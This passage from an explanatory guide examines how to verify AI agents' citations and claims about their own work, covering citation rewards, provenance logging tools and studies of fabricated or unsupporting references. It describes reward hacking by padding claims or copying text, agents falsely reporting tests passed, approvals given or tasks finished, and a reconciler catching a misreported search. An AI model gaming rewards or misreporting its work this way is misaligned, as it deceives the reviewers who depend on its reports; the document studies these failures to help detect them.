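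A citation reward adds a score for the evidence. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, give the complete formula for the one they used to train an open deep research model. It works like this:

1. Software divides the answer into claims and lists the snippets cited for each one.
2. A judge model scores recall for each claim. The score is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't.
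3. The judge scores precision as 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't.
4. The software combines recall *r* and precision *p* into a claim score, 2*rp* ÷ (*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0. This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low.
5. A claim without a citation scores 0 if the judge thinks it needs one, and 1 otherwise.
6. The software averages the claim scores to get *F*. It also works out *V*, the share of cited snippets that really are among those the agent retrieved. If the answer cites nothing, *V* is 0.

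The reward is 0.6*F* + 0.4*V*. If the judge gives half credit for 38 pallets out of 40, the reward for the five claims the agent gave the finance manager earlier is as follows.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden billed £18,400 on 12 February | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The billed price matches the ordered price | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halden delivered all 40 pallets | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
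| Payment is due by 14 March | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The company has not already paid | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average, *F*, is 0.73. All the cited documents exist, so *V* is 1, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.84. This is high for an answer that is wrong about the delivery and has no evidence on whether the company has already paid, partly because an answer gets 0.4 just for citing only documents that exist.

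### How rewards invite padding

The agent in this example could raise its reward without finding any better evidence. If it added five easy claims with perfect citations, such as the invoice number and Halden's address, *F* would rise to 0.87 and the reward to 0.92. If it left out the delivery and the payment history, the reward would reach the maximum of 1. Adding extra citations to the same claim also does little to lower the reward, because the judge checks the relevance of all the claim's snippets as one combined text.

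Besides this reward, Shao and colleagues use a separate set of criteria for each question, which is their main defence. A criterion such as "states whether the company has already paid" would penalise the omission. During training, a language model compares the answers and writes new criteria, including negative ones that penalise tricks it detects. One trick they mention is copying retrieved text word for word to get high citation precision, much like the shortcut Gao and colleagues tested.

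They also use a small format reward, and 0.3 of it goes to any answer with at least one citation in the right format, whatever it points to. This is an easy way to teach the format, but by itself it would teach a model to add one citation and stop. Training of this kind raised the model's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test that grades citations along with content. The citation reward may have contributed little to this gain, because the researchers ran part of the training with and without it and got comparable performance. *DEEPRUBRIC* likewise gives citation quality a weight of only 0.2 in its total reward, compared with 0.5 for criteria about the content.

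A reward that counts citations without opening them is much worse. Naboulsi tested what such a reward would favour by building a simple preference model that learned only from surface features of citations and had no information about whether the sources existed. It scored post-trained models' answers above base models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. Post-training had also raised fabrication in those models from 4.8% to 56.7%, so the higher scores usually went to the models that fabricated more.

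This pattern looks like reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The models may just have been following the instruction to cite, and the study didn't change any model's training reward to find out. The risk is still practical, because language models often judge answers without access to the sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of language models judging this way with people's preferences.

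Zhang and colleagues designed their reward to discourage padding. Software breaks each training question into separate factual statements. A statement counts only if the answer names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements. The software reads at most 20 cited addresses, so an agent can't gain by citing hundreds. A final answer scores 0 if it is wrong, regardless of its citations, and 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for evidence if it is right.

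Their tests suggest that these restrictions improve accuracy. With them in place, the smaller of their two models correctly answered 17.5% of the questions on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web search questions. Without the rule about connecting to the answer, accuracy fell to 15.1%, as the agent learned to find things that satisfied single statements but had nothing to do with the question. When wrong answers could also earn credit for evidence, accuracy fell to 13.3%.

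The reward still doesn't train everything a reviewer needs. On questions that the larger agents had all solved, the one with the citation reward supported and connected an average of 5.2 statements out of 10.1, compared with 4.0 for the agent trained only on right answers. About half the statements behind a correct answer therefore still lacked proper evidence. The judge also checks each statement against all the cited pages together, so an agent could attach every page to the wrong sentence without losing any reward. This is one reason to ask for a citation after each claim and test for it separately.

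A company can create the same incentive by requiring a minimum number of sources. Tests by Onweller and colleagues suggest that more citations can come with weaker support. GPT-5 Mini's reports contained the most cited statements of any model, 1,272, but had the weakest support of any frontier model. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the strongest support, came from a provider whose models cited less. The researchers then let two models search more before writing. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

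These results make "at least five sources" a bad requirement, although they don't prove that asking for more citations makes the citations worse. The models differ in many other ways, and the second test varied searching, not the number of citations requested. The furniture maker would do better to ask for the fewest sources that fully support each claim, which is one for most lines on an invoice.

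## Evidence for what an agent did and may do

An agent also makes claims about its own work, which a reviewer can't verify from an invoice or contract. Suppose the furniture maker's agent adds this to its recommendation: "I reconciled the February accounts. The duplicate-payment test passed. The purchasing manager approved this payment."

The agent could cite the ledger and the bank statement as evidence of the reconciliation. A reviewer can open both, but neither shows that the agent compared them. The agent could cite the procedures manual as evidence of the test, but the manual only describes the test and can't show that anyone ran it. Saved test output would be better evidence if it identified the data tested, because a pass on Monday's ledger doesn't cover a payment entered on Tuesday.

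For the approval, the agent may be able to cite an email containing the word "approved". The finance manager can open the email and confirm the wording, but she still doesn't know whether the purchasing manager sent it, which amount he was looking at, or whether he has the authority to approve that much.

A reviewer who doubts an agent's own report needs a record from software outside the agent, because a second report from the same agent doesn't help. For an approval, that record is the approval system's own entry.

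### What a record can establish

Some parts of an execution record are more reliable than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in a record by where they came from. The software that runs the agent can log a link directly, such as "this call opened this file". A person or a model can infer a link afterwards, such as "this file supports that claim". The agent can also declare a link itself, which is the weakest evidence. The agent's citations and its account of its own reasoning belong to this last group.

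The survey also separates what influenced an action from what justified it. Suppose the agent's memory holds a false note that Halden changed banks in January. The note could cause a payment to the wrong account without justifying it. Someone could test the note's influence by running the task again without it and seeing whether the payment changes. Judging whether a document justifies a payment requires someone to read it.

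A reviewer can't answer either question from more detailed logs. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step, then spending the remaining budget on the ability to replay runs and on a consistent method for judging support. This seems right for an accounts department, which would need a replay only for the few disputed payments.

### Decisions, obligations and changes

An agent can make a correct payment even though it relied on the wrong contract, skipped a required check or used a fact that has since changed. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) treats these as three separate problems of provenance, the recorded history of where information or an action came from.

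*Decision provenance* identifies the authority and facts that governed a decision. Authority here means a rule, contract or delegated power that is in force and applies to the case. An agent's citations are sound if every record it cites as governing the decision does govern it. If the decision needs every governing record, the citations are complete only if the agent also cites all of them.

Suppose version 3 of the supply contract and delivery note 881 govern the Halden payment. If the agent also cites version 2, which has expired, it can still reach the correct amount of £17,480, but its citations are unsound. A reviewer who checks only whether the cited text supports the amount may miss this, because the expired contract may contain the same wording.

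*Execution provenance* connects each obligation to evidence that someone carried it out. The company writes down in advance what counts as done, and an independent check compares the evidence with that definition. For the reconciliation, the definition might require a list matching every bank line to a ledger entry, an explanation for each unmatched line, and the closing balance taken directly from the bank. The agent's statement that it has finished only triggers the check. Failed attempts stay in the record even if a later one succeeds.

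*Change provenance* records which work depended on which version of a rule or fact. If the warehouse recounts and finds all 40 pallets, the amount owed changes, and the approval of the old amount is no longer valid. The search for duplicate invoices is still valid because it didn't depend on the pallet count.

### How Salas tested the design

Salas built a prototype called MATRIX, a layer of conventional software around a language model. The model reads documents and proposes decisions, while fixed rules control what enters the record and when a task can close.

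The decision test used five invented workplace scenarios and 13 records, including drafts, expired waivers and research notes. Each system ran every scenario three times. A model that retrieved records and answered directly chose the correct action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that didn't govern the decision. In the scenario where no policy covered a proposed use of biometric data, it cited a research note in all three runs.

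One version of MATRIX searched for governing records only when a planning step flagged a need. It chose correctly in all 15 runs and made no unsupported citations. Another version searched for them in every scenario and cited an irrelevant exception in two runs. The fixed rules couldn't prevent this because the model still decided which records applied. MATRIX also used more model calls than the direct approach, which had no separate citation check. Adding one might have closed the gap.

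In the completion test, both systems had the same six-step plan, already reviewed by the model, for taking on a new supplier. The step concerning a data processing agreement lacked the required evidence. In all three runs, the system without MATRIX closed the case, while MATRIX kept the step open. In a second version of the test, MATRIX named the missing evidence, checked a new attempt and then closed the case.

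The plan was correct in every run, so this result shows that reviewing a plan can't replace checking the work. It doesn't show how often agents falsely report that they have finished, because Salas planted the missing evidence and set up the comparison system to accept its own completion claims.

In the change test, a new privacy rule affected one of the six steps. MATRIX repeated only that step in each of three runs, for a total of three repeats. The comparison system safely repeated all six steps each time, for a total of 18. Salas told both systems about the new rule, so the test didn't measure whether either could detect a change. Repeating only the affected steps also depends on recording every dependency, since a missing one would leave outdated work in place.

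Another test should worry anyone planning to write such rules. Salas wrote a rule that sent a case to a person if a required type of authority was missing. On his own cases, it stopped all 12 runs with something missing, none of which the model had proposed to escalate, and raised no false alarms in 120 complete runs.

He then tried the approach on 30 synthetic case files prepared separately from the rule. It blocked all 23 incomplete files but also all seven complete ones. After a repair, and on a larger set of files, it let through only three of 20 complete ones. AI reviewers, not people, had judged which files were complete, so the exact figures may not mean much. Still, the error was in the rule, which the software had applied correctly. A company should test its definition of "done" on old cases that its staff have already judged before using it to block payments.

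### From a claim back to the work

Even a complete log is hard to use if a reviewer has to read thousands of lines to check one sentence. LEDGER, which Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe in *LEDGER*, lets her start from the agent's claim and work backwards. It builds its map of the work in five steps:

1. **Capture.** LEDGER runs alongside the agent, which needs no changes. The prototype works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Small programs called hooks run at set moments, such as before and after a tool call or when the agent asks for permission. They save each event and copy the session transcript, which is the main source because hooks can miss some activity.
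2. **Trace Records.** Software sorts the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other types, with a link from each record to the original line. It also reports any lines it doesn't recognise.
3. **Evidence Nodes.** A second AI agent, the tracer, groups related records into units of work, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
4. **Workflow Nodes.** The tracer groups those units into phases. The categories are context, plan, inspect, execute, validate and claim.
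5. **Typed links.** The tracer connects the nodes with labels for how they relate, such as *uses*, *produces*, *checked_by* and *supports*.

To check the agent's claim "I reconciled the February accounts", the finance manager might follow a *supports* link back to a list of unmatched lines. From there, a *produces* link would lead to the script that made the list, and *uses* links to the ledger extract and the bank statement. She could then open the script's saved output and see whether it covered the whole month.

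The first two steps follow fixed rules, so the same transcript always produces the same records. The other three depend on a model's interpretation, which can be incomplete or wrong. A *supports* link is therefore a suggestion about where to look, and the finance manager should open the records underneath it when a claim is decisive.

She should also check what kind of record she has opened. The transcript includes the agent's messages, so a Trace Record may accurately preserve the sentence "the test passed" even if the test failed. The result returned by the testing tool is much better evidence of whether it passed.

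Kim and colleagues offer two case studies as evidence. In one, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. After the code passed its tests, the agent looked at how similar functions handle missing points in the network, added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run, but a reviewer could see from the trace which test covered the original function and which covered the safeguard.

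In the other, Codex analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because an optional piece of software was missing. LEDGER linked the failure to the repair, the successful second run, and the tables and plot behind the final report.

These examples show that the design can produce a useful map. The paper doesn't measure whether reviewers found more errors or worked faster with it, and it leaves for future work whether the same session would produce the same map twice.

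### Comparing the agent's account with independent logs

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, take a different approach and ask the agent to keep its own structured account. In their Agent Execution Record, the agent writes down why it took each step, what it observed and what it concluded. Separate software then checks the factual parts of this account against three logs that the agent can read but not change:

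- a proxy between the agent and its tools records each request and response;
- a shell logger records each command before it runs;
- a file watcher records when files appear, change or disappear.

After the session, a program called a reconciler compares the agent's account with the logs. The agent may have invented an action that appears only in its account, or hidden one that appears only in the logs. The reconciler also compares the tool names and inputs, then records a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, an agent reports searching the Montreal region, but its request was for Ashburn. The comparison reveals this error without anyone having to infer the agent's reasoning.

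A high fidelity score doesn't mean the agent's conclusions are right. The checks described in the paper compare tool names and inputs but not results, so an agent could search the correct ledger, misreport what it found and still score well. The reconciler also can't confirm the agent's reasons for acting. The proxy saves the tool's response, though, so a reviewer can compare it with the agent's account.

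The design also includes a chain of authority, which shows who delegated the task and what the agent may do. In the paper's example, the chain traces the task to an automatic alert and an engineering team, and the agent has permission only to read monitoring data. None of the three logs verifies that chain. The furniture maker would have to compare it with its own access system, since an agent could write "approved by purchasing" in the record as easily as in an email.

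The design has less supporting evidence than LEDGER. Vispute and Kadam mention an early deployment on an agent that diagnoses technical faults, but have only planned their full evaluation.

### Asking a model to explain the log

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful way to review a long log than having a language model summarise it. Their system splits the user's goal into requirements and infers from the agent's next action whether the agent treated each one as resolved. It then looks for evidence in the log, keeping the agent's own notes and tool inputs separate from what the tools returned. If the agent moved on with neither sort of evidence, the system labels the requirement "ungrounded".

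The researchers compared the resulting reports with reports that people wrote from the original logs. For agents that alternate between reasoning and using tools, the system's reports matched an average of 90% of the requirement entries in the human versions. When the same model filled in the whole report at once, the average was 8%. The scoring counted any error in an entry as a complete miss, and it used the researchers' own format, which probably favoured their method. Even so, the gap is large enough that a quick summary is a poor basis for approving a payment.

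If the agent's own notes are the only evidence, the system labels the requirement "self grounded" and counts the agent's behaviour as consistent with the evidence. That is too generous for checking a claim such as "I reconciled the accounts", where the finance manager should insist on output from a tool or another system.

### What nobody has tested yet

A company can't yet choose a recording system by comparing scores on a standard test. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that evaluates the whole chain of evidence, tools, memory, traces, safety and recovery from errors. Citation benchmarks check claims against sources, while tool benchmarks mostly check actions and their results. There is also no agreed measure of how complete a record is, partly because missing items can't be counted from the record itself.

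The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed their citations, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside its collection. Until one is found, a buyer can run a small trial. The furniture maker could remove a delivery note or make a tool call fail, then check whether the record shows the problem and whether the task stays open.

The survey found little reporting of tamper-evident records, which reveal whether someone changed them later. Making a log read-only for the agent doesn't stop an administrator from editing it. That risk matters most in a dispute, when the company holding the log may be at fault. Several companies may also each hold only part of the evidence. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that responsibility can't be assigned properly without records covering every party whose software or decisions contributed to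 the harm.

### A refund

Suppose the furniture maker's customer service agent reports, "Refunded £144 to Priya Nair for the broken chair on order 5518. The sales manager approved it." Nair had bought four chairs at £160 each with a 10% discount. To check this report, the reviewer needs both documents and records.

| Question | What the agent can cite | What the reviewer also needs |
|---|---|---|
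| Was she eligible? | The order and the returns policy | The warehouse's inspection entry for the chair, and a log showing which version of the policy the agent opened |
| Was the amount right? | The price and discount: £160 − £16 = £144 | The card payment of £576 for four chairs, and the payment provider's list of earlier refunds on the order |
| Who had authority? | The policy that lets sales managers approve refunds | The approval system's entry with the manager's login, the order, the amount and the time, plus his refund limit that day |
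| Did the refund go through? | Nothing that settles it | The payment provider's response with a reference, the amount and the status |

The reviewer should check the times of the records as well as their contents. If the manager approved the refund at 15:10 and the agent sent it at 14:55, the agent acted without approval, even though both records are genuine. An approval for one £144 refund doesn't cover a second refund of the same amount. If the agent's first request timed out and the agent tried again, the provider may have processed both, so the reviewer should look at the provider's full list of refunds instead of relying on one successful response.

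"Accepted" may mean only that the provider has received the request. The company should wait for a status that confirms Nair has her money before the agent tells her so.

Suppose the warehouse finds it inspected the wrong chair. The eligibility decision and the approval both relied on that inspection, so someone has to review them again. The payment record is still accurate because the money has left the company. Cancelling the approval won't bring it back, so someone has to decide whether to ask Nair for the £144.

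## Invented, dead and unsupporting citations

A citation can point to a source that never existed, one that has since disappeared, or one that doesn't support the claim. A reviewer who clicks an invented or dead link gets an error page and knows at once that something is wrong. An unsupporting citation opens a real page about the right subject, so the reviewer notices the problem only by reading the page. On the evidence so far, this is also the most common of the three errors.

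### Invented and dead links

An error page looks the same whether the cited page has disappeared or never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch told the two apart with software that requested each cited address and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a failed link stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and hallucinated if it had none, meaning that the model had probably made the link up.

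They checked about 23,000 links that ten models had given in answer to 100 research questions. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 18.5% of the links failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had no archived copy. These are the results for five of the ten:

| System | Links that failed | No archived copy | Archived copy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
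| OpenAI's deep research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Google's deep research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than models with a simple search tool (10.7% versus 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links, so the conclusion depends mostly on one product. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight simpler systems. The researchers suggest that Google's agent may combine parts of real addresses into new ones, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has opened, but they couldn't see inside either system.

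All these rates are approximate. The paper calls its rates lower bounds, partly because pages that refused the software's request weren't counted as failures. But a real page missing from the archive counts as invented, which raises the rate of invented citations. The answers also came from an existing collection, so some links may have worked when the model cited them.

A larger test covered three newer models and 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Of 168,021 links, 8.2% failed. Business had the lowest failure rate (5.4%) and theology the highest (11.4%), but the choice of model could matter more than the field. In healthcare, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question, compared with Gemini's 11 or so, but its links failed twice as often.

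Software can remove most of these links before a reviewer sees them. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker called urlhealth and let three models use it while answering 435 of the questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A table in the same paper lists GPT-5.1's share of dead and probably invented links as 2.4%, perhaps because that figure includes links the model proposed and then dropped.

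The checker could not classify 10 to 20% of links, mostly because the site blocked it or limited its requests. The researchers opened 600 such links from the earlier test in a real browser and found that 89% belonged to working sites. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still bad. A company would do better to have software reject failed links than to rely on the model to act on the warning.

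The furniture maker can check whether a cited invoice exists more reliably than anyone can check a source on the open web, because it has a complete list of its own invoices. If an agent cites invoice 2207 and the purchasing system has no such number, the software can block the output. A deletion log would show whether the invoice once existed.

### References that look complete

Many references have no link for the reviewer to click. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers models answering questions about neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. More than a quarter of the references matched no real publication. Many of these named a recognisable journal and had plausible authors, volume numbers and page numbers, so a clinician could tell they were invented only by searching a database.

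Citations to real sources can also contain wrong details. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked 2,736 references that the chatbot gave for orthopaedic guidelines. Of these, 7.1% were fabricated, but only 49.3% were correct in every detail. The most common mistake, in 37% of references, was a wrong article number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Someone who looks up a wrong number may find a real article about something else, as happened with the case number in the Haringey document. Similarly, an accounting agent that cites invoice 2270 instead of 2207 could send the finance manager to another supplier's invoice.

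These two medical studies tested models answering questions directly. An agent with a search tool should do better, though not every agent does. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article on medical uses, describes a test in which Keplinger et al. (2025) had five deep research systems write a review of dermatology research. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's system led to an identifiable work, and about 70% were completely correct. Of the references from Google's and Perplexity's systems, 47 to 50% had fake authors or titles.

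Wong and colleagues nevertheless write that the latest models have "largely solved" the problem of blatantly fabricated references. That is hard to reconcile with the figures for Google and Perplexity, unless those systems have improved a lot since the test. The authors also tried one question with OpenAI's system and found that every citation was accurate. They sensibly warn readers not to expect the same result on every task.

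Keplinger et al. also found that more than half of the cited statements from OpenAI's system, which had the best references in the test, contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source.

False references have also reached paying clients. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, which cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A law academic spotted the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, has since reported false references in other consultancies' work. It has a commercial interest in finding them, so anyone relying on its reports should look up the references themselves.

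These cases involve published reports, not agent actions, so they don't show how often an agent's payment advice rests on an invented document. Publication also gave outsiders a chance to catch the errors. Nobody outside the furniture maker will see the agent's recommendation about Halden, so the finance manager is probably the only person who might check its sources.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

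Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC made the most detailed comparison of unsupporting citations. They gave 14 models web search and questions from a pool of 130, and told them to write cited reports. Software then split each report into sentences, matched each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. It checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

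| Model | Questions with a cited report | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
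| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Fewer than half of the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported the facts, although nearly all were relevant and only one of its 2,159 links failed. A buyer who tested only links would rank it among the best. Newer or larger models weren't necessarily better. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

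Each model seems to have answered 30 questions rather than 130. Every figure in the "Questions with a cited report" column is a multiple of one thirtieth, and some, such as 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions. If each model did answer only 30, Pixtral Large's score for facts rests on five reports, and small differences between the other models may not mean much.

### What counted as a failure

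The range of 39 to 77% for the frontier models also depends on how the test scored each citation. The judge passed a citation if the page supported the facts or was consistent with them, and failed it if the page contradicted the facts or didn't mention them, or if the judge was uncertain.

The scores also depend on the rule that applied each citation to the uncited sentences before it. Suppose the agent writes four sentences about Halden and cites the supply contract after the last one. If the contract supports only that last sentence, the passage scores 25%, even if the agent meant the citation only for that sentence. A model that cites every sentence separately avoids this penalty, so part of the gap between models may come from their citation habits.

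The software also compared each sentence with one source at a time. The agent's claim about the price match needs both the invoice and the purchase order to support it, so it would probably fail against each one alone.

The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each source, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't say whether the fact check had the same limit. If it did, a correct citation to page 40 of a contract would fail the fact check.

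Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Model judges make mistakes on this task. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight of them scored between 0.65 and 0.75 out of 1 for spotting factual support in a deliberately difficult set.

Most of these scoring choices probably lower the figures, so the figures shouldn't be read as rates of false statements. They better reflect what a reviewer would find on opening the nearest citation. If the finance manager can't tell whether a page supports a sentence, the citation doesn't help her check it, whatever the agent intended.

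Other studies also find that citations often fail to support the statements they accompany. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu et al. (2025) found about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search unsupported by their sources. DeepTRACE, an audit of AI search and deep research systems, found citation accuracy of 40 to 80%. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from four AI search engines, yet people rated the answers' usefulness at an average of 4.5 out of 5. The studies used different systems and measures, so they can't show whether citations have improved since 2023. Together, though, they suggest that Onweller and colleagues' result is not merely a product of their scoring.

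When a cited page doesn't support a claim, another page the agent found may support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. For many claims, the evidence was on a page that the same answer cited for something else. For another 14 to 53% of claims, it was on a page that the search found but the answer never cited. Claims with no support on any of these pages were less accurate. If the agent cites the delivery note for the payment date, the finance manager may find the date on the invoice cited two lines below, but a correct citation would have saved her time.

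### Results for newer models

The newest models Onweller and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they didn't test. In that study, models were asked to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, which were then checked against the source. The figures below show the share of claims with a quotation that passed this check. The narrow rule counted only the citations closest to a claim, and the wide rule also counted those further away.

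| Model | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The newest models almost always put a genuine quotation next to the claim, so a reviewer rarely has to guess which sentence the quotation belongs to. The rule for uncited sentences in Onweller and colleagues' test should therefore matter less for these models, at least when someone asks them for quotations.

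The study doesn't show that support has improved as much, because it checked only whether the quotations were genuine. GPT-5.4 passed this quotation test on more than 98% of claims, while in Onweller and colleagues' test its cited pages supported the facts less than half the time. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a near-perfect quotation score doesn't establish that sources support the claims. A company that uses a newer model should test support on a sample of its own documents, especially as Onweller and colleagues tested only web pages.

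### More searching, weaker support

Onweller and colleagues found that when they let two models search more, the share of citations that supported the facts fell unevenly. The table gives this share at each limit on tool calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
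| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 33 percentage points between two and ten calls, changed much less between ten and 100, and then fell by more than half. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more gradually. The links kept working and the sources stayed on topic throughout, so a reviewer who only glanced at the sources would have noticed no change.

The researchers' explanation is information overload, in which a model given more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out other causes. A model that reads more may write more detailed sentences, which contain more details that could fail the check. It may also combine facts from several pages, which the scoring penalises because it checks one page at a time. The paper doesn't report how many citations it scored at each setting. A report based on two tool calls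 may contain very few, so the high starting figures could be unreliable.

An agent that makes fewer searches can miss evidence that matters to a business decision. With only two tool calls, it may cite the invoice and the purchase order correctly but never find the email disputing the delivery. The furniture maker could let the agent search widely, then have it write each claim from only the documents needed for that claim.

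### Where errors start

Many deep research systems divide the work between several agents, which can lose a fact or its source at each handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three such systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. These were the top three open-source systems on a public ranking.

The systems share three main roles. Searchers condense the web pages they find, researchers turn that material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

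Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received. This let them separate the mistakes an agent introduced from those it inherited, and sort the new ones into four types. Suppose an orchestrator receives this note from a researcher: "The company ordered 40 pallets (purchase order). Halden delivered 38 (delivery note 881). Halden says all 40 left its yard."

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example in the final report |
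|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input doesn't fully support the sentence | "Halden has agreed to send the missing pallets." |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on input that had no citation | "Halden says it sent all 40 pallets." |
| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the agent dropped it | "Halden delivered 38 pallets", with no source |
| Insufficient citations | The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all | "Halden delivered 38 of the 40 pallets ordered", citing only the delivery note |

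A reviewer should handle these errors differently. She should remove or investigate a hallucinated sentence, because it may be false. If a citation was dropped, the fact it supported may still be correct, and the execution record may show where it came from.

The researchers ran 20 questions through each system and sampled up to 200 sentences or extracts from each component. The table gives the share with a mistake.

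| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | None | None |
| Reporter | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made the fewest mistakes when they worked from a single page. AI-Q's summaries are the exception among the searchers because each one combines the pages found for a search, while the other two systems summarise one page at a time. Many of the mistakes seem to begin when agents combine documents, which fits Onweller and colleagues' result on searching.

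The choice of model matters as well. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and a much smaller model as its researcher. TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout, and hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its final reports. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues didn't swap models within a system, so they can't separate the model's effect from the design's.

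Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent lost some support avoidably because its agents cited internal notes by code, and the final report sometimes kept the code instead of the original web address. Readers couldn't open those notes, so the researchers gave no credit for the citations.

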